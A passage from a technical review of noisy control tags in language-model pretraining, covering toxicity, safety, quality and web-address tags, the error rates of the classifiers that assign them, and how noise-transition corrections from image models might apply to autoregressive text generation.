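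The simplest scheme has two tags, such as "good" and "bad". In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens, with one of these tags before every sentence except a random 1%. They based the tags on scores from Detoxify, a classifier that outputs the probability that a text is toxic. They scored each sentence separately because Detoxify was trained mainly on short online comments. They found that tagging every sentence worked much better than using one tag for a whole document.

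The cutoff was a toxicity probability of only 0.00056, so even a sentence that Detoxify rated 99.9% likely to be harmless got the tag "bad". Korbak and colleagues chose this cutoff by comparing how toxic the resulting models were and how closely their predictions matched those of the much larger GPT-3. They don't report how many sentences it marked as "bad", but many of those were probably acceptable. A strict cutoff makes sense if users will only ask for "good" text, because losing a harmless sentence from the "good" examples does less damage than leaving in an insult for the model to imitate.

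To generate text, they started with the "good" tag and blocked both tags from appearing again. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. They also used another language model to search for prompts that provoke offensive replies. The most effective prompts drew replies with an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. But Detoxify produced both the tags and these scores, so an insult it can't recognize would count as harmless in both the training data and the output.

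Korbak and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other scorers. Scrubadub searches for private information, using patterns for things like phone numbers and a neural network that finds the names of people, places and organizations. One match was enough to tag a sentence "bad", so a sentence that named a famous politician could be tagged "bad" without revealing anything private. The other scorer, pycodestyle, checks each line of a Python program against a published style guide. Its tags should contain few errors, because the guide consists mostly of rules that a program can check, while toxicity has no such rules.

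### Harmfulness tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tagged only unsafe text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) with both a prompted language model and a smaller classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores, and kept the higher score. In each passage classed as unsafe, they inserted a warning marker at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

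Their 1.7-billion-parameter language model learned to predict this marker along with ordinary words. During generation, a search method called SafeBeam extends several candidate texts by one token at a time, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. The user never requests a tag, but tagging errors still matter because SafeBeam can only avoid the kinds of text that carried the marker in training.

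Maini and colleagues measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless math problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% with ordinary pretraining data. Rewriting harmful pages and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%, and the full method with tags and SafeBeam lowered it to 8.4%. A model with ordinary pretraining that saw the tags only in finetuning had a rate of about 30%. Comparing that rate with 8.4% probably exaggerates the value of early tagging, since the rewritten data also contributed to the better result.

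Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested introducing the tags and rewritten data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it and after 60%, using only safe text until then. With SafeBeam, the earliest start gave the safest output. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tags, one of the later starts was often safest. A developer who wants to steer with tags therefore has reason to use them from the beginning, but any systematic errors in the tags will then affect all of training.

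### Quality and topic tags

Tags can also describe how useful a text is. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) put an educational quality score in front of 90% of their training documents. A classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings assigned the scores, and the dataset kept only documents that scored at least 3 out of 5. Prompting the trained model with "Quality Score: 5" raised its average on nine benchmarks from 46.6% to 47.0%, but an ordinary model scored 46.7%, so the tag hardly helped.

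The rounding may be part of the problem, because it left only three possible tags. A document with a score of 3.51 shares its tag with one at 4.49 but not with one at 3.49. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping one decimal place raised the benchmark average to 47.3%, even without a quality tag at test time. The gain is small, but it suggests that reducing a score to a few tags discards information the model could use.

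The first of these two studies also tried tags for topic and format. Classifiers assigned each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, giving 576 combinations. Supplying a suitable combination at test time raised the benchmark average from 46.7% to 47.5%. A transition matrix for these tags would have 331,200 independent entries, compared with 9,900 for the 100 image classes on which estimates of T failed. Other schemes tag documents with web addresses or, in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), with hundreds of features that a neural network has learned.

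### How often the scorers are wrong

Maini and colleagues tested their scorers on educational web pages that GPT-4o-mini had also scored. The table shows the share of unsafe pages that each scorer found, first with unsafe defined as a score of at least 1, then as a score of at least 3.

| Scorer | Found, score 1 or more | Found, score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 10% | 26% |
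| Small classifier (gte-base) | 77% | 68% |
| Larger classifier (gte-large) | 89% | 66% |
| Prompted language model (Qwen 2.5-7B) | 89% | 52% |
| Higher score of gte-base and Qwen | 95% | 75% |

The profanity checker missed nearly all the unsafe pages in this collection, so most of them must contain no obvious swearing. The combined scorer, which Maini and colleagues used for their training data, still scored a quarter of the pages that should have received 3 or more below 3. These figures measure agreement with another language model, and people might have scored some pages differently.

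Maini and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss fewer unsafe pages, so they gave each unsafe example 100 times the weight of a safe one when training the larger classifiers. Some of the language models they tried as scorers flagged harmless pages. One gave 4 out of 5 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the article joked about the end of the world and called the sun a ball of radiation. A smaller model gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

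A later audit found false alarms on a much larger scale. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied Maini and colleagues' classifier to Dolma 3, a large open collection of pretraining text. The classifier gave 4.7% of the documents a score of 3 or more, the study's cutoff for harmful text. Minder and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of these documents. Of 975 documents with the highest score, only 2.7% kept it, and 61% were rated harmless, with a score of 0 or 1. Of the sampled documents with a score of 3, 85% fell below the cutoff.

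These figures allow a rough estimate of the total. Documents with a score of 3 make up 2.7% of the collection, and those with a score of 5 make up 1.0%. Even if every document with a score of 4 was truly harmful, about 62% of the flagged documents were false alarms. These false alarms make up only about 3% of the collection. As in the earlier example, when harmful documents are rare, a low error rate among harmless ones can mean that most flagged documents are harmless.

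The false alarms were concentrated in certain kinds of harmless text, typically domain registration records, search-engine spam, safety data sheets for chemicals, and source code. The classifier's training data consisted mostly of ordinary web pages, with some toxic comments and forum posts, so it probably included few documents of these kinds. A T measured on web pages may therefore be wrong for Dolma 3, because the harmless documents in the two collections differ.

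The false alarms did little harm in Minder and colleagues' work because they marked flagged documents by inserting short comments in which a well-behaved assistant reflects on the text, and they added similar comments to a random sample of harmless documents. If they had used a "bad" tag instead, a model that matched the data would have responded to the tag with harmless text, including registration records and source code, more than half the time. Their audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

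A document's length can affect how likely it is to be mistagged. Maini and colleagues' classifiers score long documents in pieces and keep the highest score. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 20 harmless pieces would have an 18% chance.

Scoring very short pieces creates a different problem because it removes context. A history book may quote an insult to condemn it, but a classifier that receives only the quoted sentence can't take the condemnation into account. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues report separate error rates for quotations, dialect or politely worded hostility.

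Accuracy figures can easily leave out borderline texts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for continuations that a judge model considered safe, instead of using tags. To collect training examples for the judge, they asked a larger model about each text eight times and kept only texts with eight identical answers. The judge soon reached an average reward of 0.94, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy would probably be lower on a full corpus, which would include the texts on which the larger model's answers differed.

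### What happens when the text determines the tag

Suppose again that a corpus is 90% acceptable and 10% toxic, and that the classifier flags 5% of the acceptable documents and 80% of the toxic ones. This time, its errors depend entirely on the kind of document. All the false alarms are crime novels and war reporting, and all the toxic documents it misses are politely worded. The true T is the same as before, and we know it exactly.

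To apply the correction, let g be the share of the corpus that belongs to a given kind and carries the tag "good", and let b be the share of that kind with the tag "bad". Inverting T gives

acceptable = (0.80g − 0.20b) / 0.75
toxic = (0.95b − 0.05g) / 0.75.

If the errors were class-conditional, these formulas would recover how much of each kind is acceptable and how much is toxic. Here they give the following:

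| Kind of document | True share | Tag | Estimated acceptable | Estimated toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acceptable | 85.5% | "good" | 91.2% | −5.7% |
| Acceptable but flagged | 4.5% | "bad" | −1.2% | 5.7% |
| Openly toxic | 8.0% | "bad" | −2.1% | 10.1% |
| Veiled toxic | 2.0% | "good" | 2.1% | −0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 90.0% | 10.0% |

The totals are exactly right, so a developer who checked only the overall share of toxic text would miss the error. But every row contains a negative share, which is impossible. Under T, 5% of acceptable documents of every kind should be tagged "bad". None of the ordinary documents are, so the formula can balance the equation only with a negative amount of toxic text. It puts the crime novels in the toxic class for a similar reason, since 95% of them should be tagged "good" if they were acceptable, and none are.

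We could set the negative numbers to zero and rescale the rest. The acceptable class would then be 2.3% veiled toxic documents, with ordinary acceptable documents making up the rest. The toxic class would be 36% crime novels and war reporting. These are the same proportions as in the original "good" and "bad" piles, so the correction would achieve nothing.

Forward correction can't produce negative shares, because it starts from the model's own probabilities, but it can still misclassify veiled toxic text and crime novels. This happens if training chooses the class sizes, and how much of each kind of document belongs to each class, to make the observed documents and tags as likely as possible. Veiled toxic text always carries the tag "good". Under the matrix model, an acceptable document gets that tag with probability 0.95 and a toxic one with probability 0.20, so the best fit puts all of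 the veiled text in the acceptable class. Crime novels always carry the tag "bad", for which the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.80, so the best fit puts them all in the toxic class.

Forward correction puts every document tagged "good" in the acceptable class and every document tagged "bad" in the toxic class, so it returns the original tags unchanged. The classes now also have the wrong sizes, 87.5% and 12.5%. If we force them to be 90% and 10%, the fit enlarges the acceptable class and shrinks the toxic one, but no kind of document moves from one to the other.

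None of this contradicts the proofs for the image methods, because they assume class-conditional errors.

Estimating T from the tags would make the problem worse, because a network that has learned to imitate the classifier can predict every tag with certainty. The anchor-point method and VolMinNet would then both estimate an error rate of zero.

A separate matrix for each kind of document doesn't solve the problem either. For politely worded text, this classifier outputs "good" whether the text is toxic or not, so both rows of the matrix are the same and it has no inverse. The classifier computes the tag from the text alone, so the tag can't add evidence about the true class beyond what the text already provides. A correction needs other information, such as trusted labels for some politely worded documents or a better classifier.

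To learn the real difference between acceptable and toxic text, a language model would have to ignore the wrong tags. AC-GAN did something similar only when the label errors followed no regular pattern. A classifier's errors are regular because a fixed program produces them, and a large language model can probably learn the pattern.

### Random errors and human errors

A researcher could test a matrix correction on text by flipping tags at random, as in the image experiments. With the same T, 80% of the veiled toxic documents would get the tag "bad", whereas the real classifier gives it to none of them. For these documents, g would be 0.4% and b would be 1.6%, and the formulas would correctly give 0% acceptable and 2.0% toxic. The correction works here because random flipping gives similar documents different tags, in proportions that reveal their class. A real classifier, however, usually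 gives similar documents the same tag, except near the cutoff.

Random flips can also make the correction look better than it is. Suppose a researcher treats Detoxify's tags as the truth, flips 20% of them and then recovers the originals. The experiment would count as a complete success, although the recovered tags would still contain all of Detoxify's mistakes. A fairer test would tag the training text with a weak classifier, leave the classifier's errors as they are, and judge the generated text by careful human ratings.

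Human annotation errors fall between random flips and classifier errors. People find some texts harder than others, so their errors depend on the content. But two people may also disagree about the same text, and one person may judge it differently on another day, so the text doesn't fully determine the tag. Suppose that annotators recognize 90% of openly toxic documents and 40% of veiled ones. They would catch 80% of all toxic documents, as in the original T. If they also flag 5% of the acceptable documents, the correction has these effects on veiled toxic text:

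| Source of the errors | Tagged "bad" | Assigned to the toxic class by inverting T |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 80% | 100% |
| Human annotators | 40% | 47% |
| Classifier | 0% | −7% |

The correction helps only a little with the human tags, which is consistent with the small gains on the real label errors in Clothing1M.

Language models used as judges can fall into the same middle category if their answers vary from run to run. Minder and colleagues used a judge to choose the model that wrote their comments and to refine that model's instructions. Even with the judge's own instructions unchanged, its agreement with human reviewers could change by about 0.13 between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Asking a judge about each document several times would show which texts get inconsistent answers, but would not reveal a mistake the judge makes every time.

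## What would the corrections look like in an autoregressive language model?

We assume for now that the tagging errors are class-conditional and that we know the noise transition matrix T. Human errors come closer to meeting the first assumption than a classifier's do. Kaneko and colleagues left autoregressive models to future work, and no one seems to have published an experiment that applies any of the image corrections to a text generator with noisy control tags. We therefore have to work out the details from the mathematics, with some help from experiments on related problems.

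### The next token under a noisy tag

The documents with a given noisy tag are a mixture of the clean classes, and so are their openings. If "past" stands for the tokens so far, then

p(past | ỹ) = Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · p(past | y).

The same equation holds for the past plus one more token. Dividing the longer version by the shorter one gives

p(next | past, ỹ) = Σ_y w(y) · p(next | past, y), where w(y) = S(ỹ, y) · p(past | y) / p(past | ỹ).

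Here the weight w(y) is the posterior probability that the document belongs to class y, given its tag and the text so far. Castillo and colleagues use the same sum, without a tag, to describe a model that must infer whether it is continuing a Wikipedia article or a Reddit post. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can make it produce Reddit-like text.

TDSM's formula for diffusion models is nearly identical, with scores in place of probabilities. Position in the document corresponds to the noise level. The weights equal S at the first token, as they do for a heavily noised image, and approach 0 or 1 as the text grows, as they do for a nearly clean image. The weights are easier to compute in a language model. TDSM needs a separate classifier to estimate them, while a language model can compute p(past | y) by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each token under tag y.

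### Where in the document a wrong tag does harm

In the earlier example, 36% of the documents tagged "bad" are acceptable and 2.3% of those tagged "good" are toxic. Suppose that every token favors the document's true class over the other by a factor of e^0.05, or about 1.05. The weights then develop like this:

| Tokens so far | Acceptable document tagged "bad": weight on acceptable | Toxic document tagged "good": weight on toxic |
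|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |

Real text is less regular, since a single slur can carry more evidence than 100 ordinary words.

When a user supplies only a tag, the model has no earlier text to condition on, so it samples the class of its opening with the probabilities in S. The rest of the text then stays in that class because it follows from the opening. The harm therefore comes almost entirely from the first few dozen tokens of the mistagged documents. Their later tokens mostly teach the model how to continue acceptable text under the tag "bad", and it would rarely need to do that if the openings were right.

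A small share of wrong tags hardly affects ordinary output, but it could still weaken the tag on toxic prompts, when a developer needs it most. Suppose a user supplies the tag "good" and a prompt of 100 mildly toxic tokens. A model that had learned the faulty tags would continue in the toxic class 78% of the time, even though only 2.3% of the documents tagged "good" are toxic. It would have learned that a "good" tag on toxic-looking text is probably a mistake. A model with a perfect correction would always continue a "good" tag with acceptable text, whatever the prompt.

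There is some evidence that tags matter most early in a document. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text generated from formal grammars, with and without correct metadata at the start of each document. The models trained with metadata were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but about as good with a long one. They had probably learned to rely on the metadata early in a document and on the text later.

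Using S as the weights at every position would avoid computing w, but the tag would stop having any effect late in the document. Fixed weights would fail there for the same reason that they fail in diffusion models when little noise is left.

### Why the GAN method doesn't carry over

The robust GANs corrupt the label of each generated image before the discriminator receives it. Ordinary language-model training can't include this step, because the model predicts each token of an existing document from the real tokens before it, so it never produces a document for a tag that the program chose. Corrupting the recorded tags a second time would only add errors. In the example, it would lower the toxic share of the "bad" pile from 64% to 45%.

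One could build a text GAN instead, but training it would take a lot of compute. The model would have to generate every training document one token at a time, while ordinary training processes all positions in parallel. The discriminator's gradient also can't pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, so training would need a much noisier gradient estimator.

A language model can compute the probability of any given document, which a GAN can't. The program can therefore add up the probabilities over all the clean tags, instead of having to draw a clean tag and corrupt it.

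### Forward correction of the document's likelihood

The direct counterpart of forward correction is

loss = −log Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · p(x | y),

where x is the whole document. The model receives a clean tag y as its input, and the recorded tag ỹ affects only the loss. If the model can represent the true distributions and T has an inverse, the loss is lowest on average when p(x | y) is the true distribution of each class.

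The gradient of this loss is a sum of the ordinary gradients for each tag, weighted by the tag's posterior probability given the *whole* document. Take an acceptable document of 100 tokens with the tag "bad". When the model predicts the second token, the text so far gives little evidence of the class, but the gradient for the tag "good" still gets 99% of the weight because the weights are computed from the full document. This corrects the opening, where the wrong tag would do the most harm. TDSM, by contrast, computes its weights from the degraded image alone.

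The main danger is that the model may give the tags a different meaning. Any division of the corpus that makes the text easier to predict can lower the loss, and the recorded tags are only weak evidence about which division we want. Suppose the model split the corpus 90 to 10 by some feature unrelated to toxicity, such as whether a text is fiction. The recorded tags would then fit worse, which would add about 0.29 to the average loss per document. In documents of 1,000 tokens, the fiction split would still give a lower total loss if it reduced the loss per token by just 0.0003 more than the toxicity split did. A small or half-trained model might benefit from the fiction split, but an ideal model would not, because it could predict the text equally well without any split.

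The closest test of this kind of loss comes from machine translation. *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (Shen, Ott and colleagues, 2019) replaced the token that starts each translation with a hidden tag, and used no recorded tags to define what the hidden ones should mean. When the model translated from Chinese, which doesn't mark tense on verbs, one tag came to produce the past tense and another the present. Other differences were as small as "per cent" versus "%". Hidden tags can therefore come to represent features that nobody chose, although noisy recorded tags would partly guide what they represent.

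The model may also ignore its tags. Shen and colleagues first trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to prevent overfitting. With the standard form of the loss, translations under different tags then had an overlap score of 98.5, where 100 means identical. Switching dropout off only while computing the weights reduced this to about 60. In other versions with a separate network for each tag, one tag received nearly all the training and the others produced useless translations. *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions* (2017) describes similar failures with unlabeled documents, where the model's guesses stayed almost uniform or it put every document in the same class.

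Shen and colleagues got consistently good results when a single network handled all the tags and the program updated the weights at every step. A tagged language model would naturally have this design. Starting with ordinary tagged training should help too, because each tag would already have roughly the right meaning when the correction began. If the program also has to learn T, it needs a further safeguard against swapped tags, as the robust GANs do.

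### Letting the model reassign the tags

The counterpart of DELTA alternates between two steps. A slowly changing average of recent versions of the model first scores the document under every tag:

q(y) = S(ỹ, y) · p_avg(x | y) / Σ_j S(ỹ, j) · p_avg(x | j).

The current model then trains on the document under each tag, weighted by these scores:

loss = −Σ_y q(y) · log p(x | y).

If the current model did the scoring, the updates would be the same as with the forward-corrected likelihood. Making scoring a separate step lets the developer train only on the most probable tag, or score only the beginning of the document. In the example, 200 tokens are enough for near certainty about the tag. DELTA saved computation in a similar way by testing only the most informative noise levels.

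Language models have been able to do this kind of scoring for years. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text with control codes, then used it to estimate which code a given text most likely came from. They used the scores to trace text to its probable source, not to correct the codes during training.

Reassignment can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose the averaged model wrongly makes war reporting more likely under "bad", by a factor of e^0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the factors multiply to about 22,000. A "good" tag favors the acceptable class by only 43 to 1, so the program would assign a report tagged "good" to the toxic class with 99.8% confidence. The model would then train on war reports under "bad" and assign them an even higher probability there the next time. The forward-corrected likelihood has the same weakness. One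 remedy is to limit how far the text can outweigh the tag, for example by shrinking the difference between a long document's scores under the two tags, but the weights would then no longer be exact.

A fine-tuning experiment suggests caution about trusting a model's own judgment of its labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a language model on pairs of answers after flipping some of the labels that marked the better answer. When the method used the model's own preferences to find the flipped pairs, at most half of the pairs it identified had been flipped. It therefore gave those pairs less weight instead of reversing their labels. Whole documents should be easier to judge, because they contain more text and their labels describe a broad class rather than a subtle difference between two answers.

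Pretraining also provides fewer chances to revise the class assignments. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, DELTA went through CIFAR-10 about 256 times, so it could update each picture's assignment as the network improved. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining documents only once or a few times, so the program would have to assign the first documents while the model was still poor at telling the classes apart. But a model that trains on a document once has little opportunity to memorize its wrong tag.

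### Backward correction with negative weights

The third procedure trains on every document under every tag and uses the inverse of T to weight the losses:

loss = −Σ_y T⁻¹(ỹ, y) · log p(x | y).

In the example, a document tagged "good" gets a weight of 1.07 under "good" and −0.07 under "bad". A document tagged "bad" gets a weight of 1.27 under "bad" and −0.27 under "good". For toxic documents, 80% of which are tagged "bad", the weights average exactly 1 under "bad" and 0 under "good". The average loss therefore equals the loss with clean tags.

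The negative weights leave this loss with no lower bound, so the model can keep reducing it by making a document tagged "bad" less and less likely under "good". The positive terms would stop this if there were enough similar documents under both tags. But nearly every long document is unique, so a large model could lower the probability of one odd phrase without increasing the loss on other documents. The unbiased GAN, which used the same weights, collapsed when there was a lot of noise.

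Backward correction has nevertheless worked on language models in fine-tuning. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair. If a share ε of the pairs has the answers the wrong way round, their loss is

[(1 − ε) · loss for the recorded order − ε · loss for the reverse order] / (1 − 2ε).

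GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the preferences flipped. At that flip rate, the correction gives the two losses weights of 3 and −2. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews for positivity. After 1,000 steps, the corrected model scored 0.99, the same as a model trained on clean pairs, while ordinary DPO on the same noisy pairs scored 0.88.

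This loss has no lower limit either. The correction adds a constant push toward the recorded order, even when the model already predicts that order. Chowdhury and colleagues trained for only 1.6 passes through the data, and training may have ended before the problem appeared. Pretraining also makes few passes, so their result is encouraging. But a preference pair involves a single yes-or-no judgment, while a document's loss adds up over thousands of tokens, and the model could drive the probability of each one toward zero.

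Chowdhury and colleagues also derive the forward-corrected loss for preferences, but reject it because its average differs from the clean loss. It still has the same minimizer as the clean loss, as Patrini and colleagues proved for classifiers. Chowdhury's experiments compare backward correction with a simplified version of the forward-corrected loss, so they don't show which of the two exact corrections works better on language models.

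### Costs, and the case for relabeling first

A forward pass produces the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much compute, calculates how to change its parameters. The table shows the estimated compute for training with c tags, as a multiple of ordinary training, based on this ratio.

| Method | Forward passes per document | Backward passes | Cost, 2 tags | Cost, 24 tags |
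|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tagged training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward correction, all tags | c | c | 2 | 24 |
| Forward correction, one tag drawn by weight | c | 1 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Reassignment, most probable tag only | c + 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Backward correction | c | c | 2 | 24 |
| Relabeling with a small classifier first | 1, plus the classifier | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

The passes for different tags can't reuse much of each other's computation, because a tag at the front of a document changes the network's calculations at every later position. With two tags, scoring only the first 200 tokens of a 1,000-token document would reduce the extra compute for reassignment from 67% to 13%. But with the 576 combinations of topic and format that Fan and colleagues used, even forward correction with a single backward pass would take about 193 times as much compute as ordinary training.

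Translation experiments support the rule of thumb. *Sequence to Sequence Mixture Model for Diverse Machine Translation* (2018) reports that an extra forward pass to compute the weights increased the training time of a four-component model by up to 35%, close to the 33% that the rule predicts. Shen and colleagues' models with ten hidden tags trained 2.4 times faster when the program chose one tag per sentence than when it trained on all ten.

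Relabeling avoids nearly all of this extra compute. A developer could train a classifier with forward correction, combine its output with each recorded tag to get the posterior weights, and write the most probable tag into the corpus. If the classifier had a hundredth of the language model's parameters, running it over the corpus would add about 0.3% to pretraining compute. Methods for training such a classifier already exist. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) describes how to learn a text classifier and its transition matrix together, and *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) addresses labels generated by a large language model.

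In the experiments by Na and colleagues, cleaning the labels first usually beat TDSM. The case for cleaning first looks even stronger for long documents, which normally contain enough evidence to determine the class. A developer can also check the new tags against a trusted sample before pretraining, while a correction inside the training loss may go wrong unnoticed.

Tags are harder to correct on short texts, such as the individual sentences that Korbak and colleagues tagged, which might have only 20 tokens. In the example, 20 acceptable-looking tokens tagged "bad" give a weight of 0.60 on acceptable, so changing the tag to "good" would be wrong 40% of the time. Forward correction would account for both possibilities. Leaving such sentences untagged would take less compute.

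### Related experiments on text

A few studies of controllable text generation address problems related to wrong control tags. *DuNST* trains one model to generate text for a given label and to predict labels for unlabeled text, then continues training it on its own outputs. It adds noise to keep the range of generated text from narrowing during this cycle, and control accuracy improved on three tasks. However, it fills in missing labels rather than correcting wrong ones. *FAST* (2022) notes that control codes often come from a classifier, but it addresses codes that happen to correlate with the context and doesn't use a transition matrix.

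*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) studied errors in the text itself. Its experiments left the corrupted tokens in the documents but stopped training the model to predict them. This undid none of the damage, because the model still used those tokens to predict later ones. A wrong tag at the start of a document does damage the same way, so excluding the tag from the loss would not help.

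Diffusion language models could use the image corrections most directly. Some add random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, and TDSM's formula should hold unchanged for these. Others hide some tokens and learn to fill them in. For these, the sum over clean tags still holds, with weights that depend on the visible tokens. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses such models to classify text without further training, and a version of DELTA would need the same ability. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) adds random noise to the prompt during part of training, much as Chen and colleagues added noise to their pseudo-conditions. But its prompts are correct to begin with, so the results don't show whether the noise would help against wrong tags.

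## What changes when the set of tags is open-ended?

Every correction in the last section adds up predictions over a list of clean tags. This is easy when the only tags are "good" and "bad", where T contains only two unknown numbers: how often the tagger flags an acceptable document and how often it misses a toxic one. Many tagging schemes have no short list. Some describe a text with hundreds of features at once, and others use web addresses or free descriptions, so a user can ask for a tag that never occurred in training.

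### Four kinds of tag set

The table compares the two-tag case with four larger kinds of tag set.

| Tag set | Example | Unknown numbers in T |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | "good" and "bad" | 2 |
| Many fixed classes | 100 kinds of image | 9,900 |
| Many attributes at once | 844 yes-or-no features | 1,688 if errors are independent, about 10⁵⁰⁸ if not |
| A score cut into tags | Quality from 2.5 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1 | 650 |
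| Free text or web addresses | "technology leader biography" | No limit |

With c fixed classes, T has c(c − 1) unknown entries, because each of its c rows sums to 1. T has an inverse whenever more than half the labels in every class are correct, but it is hard to estimate. Estimation already failed for 100 image classes under heavy noise.

Each added attribute doubles the number of possible attribute sets, so 844 attributes allow 2⁸⁴⁴ sets, or about 10²⁵⁴. If the tagger's errors on one attribute don't depend on the others, each attribute has its own small matrix with a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, which makes 1,688 numbers in total. The full T is then a product of these small matrices, and it has an inverse unless some attribute's two error rates add up to exactly 1. If errors can occur in any combination, T needs a separate row for each possible set, which is too many to store.

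Correcting all the attributes together is still impractical when their errors are independent. With false-alarm and miss rates of 5%, the bound for robust GANs allows a remaining mismatch to grow by a factor of 1.11 for one attribute, but by more than 10³⁸ for all 844. A developer would have to correct one or a few attributes at a time.

When a score is cut into tags, T is easy to write down but describes the errors badly. Suppose a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the program rounds to whole numbers. A document with a true score of 3.6 should get the tag 4, but it has a 37% chance of getting a 3 or less. For a document with a true score of 4.0, the chance is only 5%. Both documents belong to the same row of T, which can hold only the average error rate for all documents that should be tagged 4.

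Finer tags reduce this problem but make T harder to invert. Suppose some trait of the text rises and falls repeatedly as the true score increases. If each cycle spans a full point, the scorer's errors leave about a sixth of the variation visible in the tags. If each cycle spans half a point, they leave less than a thousandth. To recover the original variation, inverting T would have to multiply what is left by about six in the first case and by more than a thousand in the second, and it would magnify any counting errors by the same factor.

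### Tags with no row, or no true value

Filling in a row of T takes training examples that truly belong to that row's tag. A tag that a user invents after training has none, so its row in T is empty and Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for its row in S. The proofs don't cover such a tag, because any output for it would fit the training data equally well. The model's output under a new tag depends on which known tags the new one resembles, so a correction can help only indirectly, by removing errors from those known tags.

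Free descriptions also violate a more basic assumption behind T, that every document belongs to exactly one true class. A page about a chess champion's divorce could be "chess news", "celebrity gossip" or "a biography", and two careful annotators could choose different descriptions without either being wrong. The text that belongs under "a biography" would then depend on the annotators' habits, so there is no single clean distribution for a correction to recover. A description can also be mostly right but contain one false detail, or be true but leave out something important.

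Web addresses do have a true value, since a page either came from a site or didn't. But a user who supplies Wikipedia's address probably wants factual, polite prose, and a vandalized Wikipedia page still carries the correct address. A developer who wants reliable text needs to know how much of each site is reliable, and checking the addresses would not reveal that.

### Web addresses as tags

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and computed the loss on the text alone. For the last 10%, they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them.

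A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks with no address in the prompt. Ordinary training on the same number of tokens gave 55.7%, and it needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The gains at three other model sizes were smaller, between 0.2 and 0.6 points, and each result comes from a single training run. The final phase without addresses was essential, because a model that had an address on every training document averaged only 50.3% when tested without one.

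The addresses also steer the model. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses raised the ordinary model's average by only 0.1 points. In a separate test without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on commonsense questions was 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster. The paper's introduction attributes this six-point gain to the invented factquizmaster.com, but the results table lists it under Fact Monster, a real site. With Wikipedia's address, the model was several times less likely to produce toxic output than an ordinary model given no address.

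In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, and the benchmark average stayed at 56.7%. The model can apparently learn faster from addresses that only mark which documents belong together. This result may not extend to steering with an invented address, because a new random string would not resemble anything the model had learned from.

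Neither experiment tests wrong tags. The random strings only rename the sites, so the corresponding T has a single 1 in every row and loses no information. The invented addresses appear only in prompts. A test of wrong tags would give some pages the address of another site. If 20% of pages received the address of a randomly chosen page, a model that matched the data would respond to Wikipedia's address with ordinary web text about a fifth of the time.

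Estimating a separate error rate for every address would be impossible. The most common 2% of addresses in this collection have more than about 100 documents each and cover 65.1% of the data. The remaining 98% have too few documents to estimate how often their tags are wrong, but they still help the model, which lost some of its advantage when Gao and colleagues replaced the rarer addresses with "unknown".

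### When the content of a tag matters

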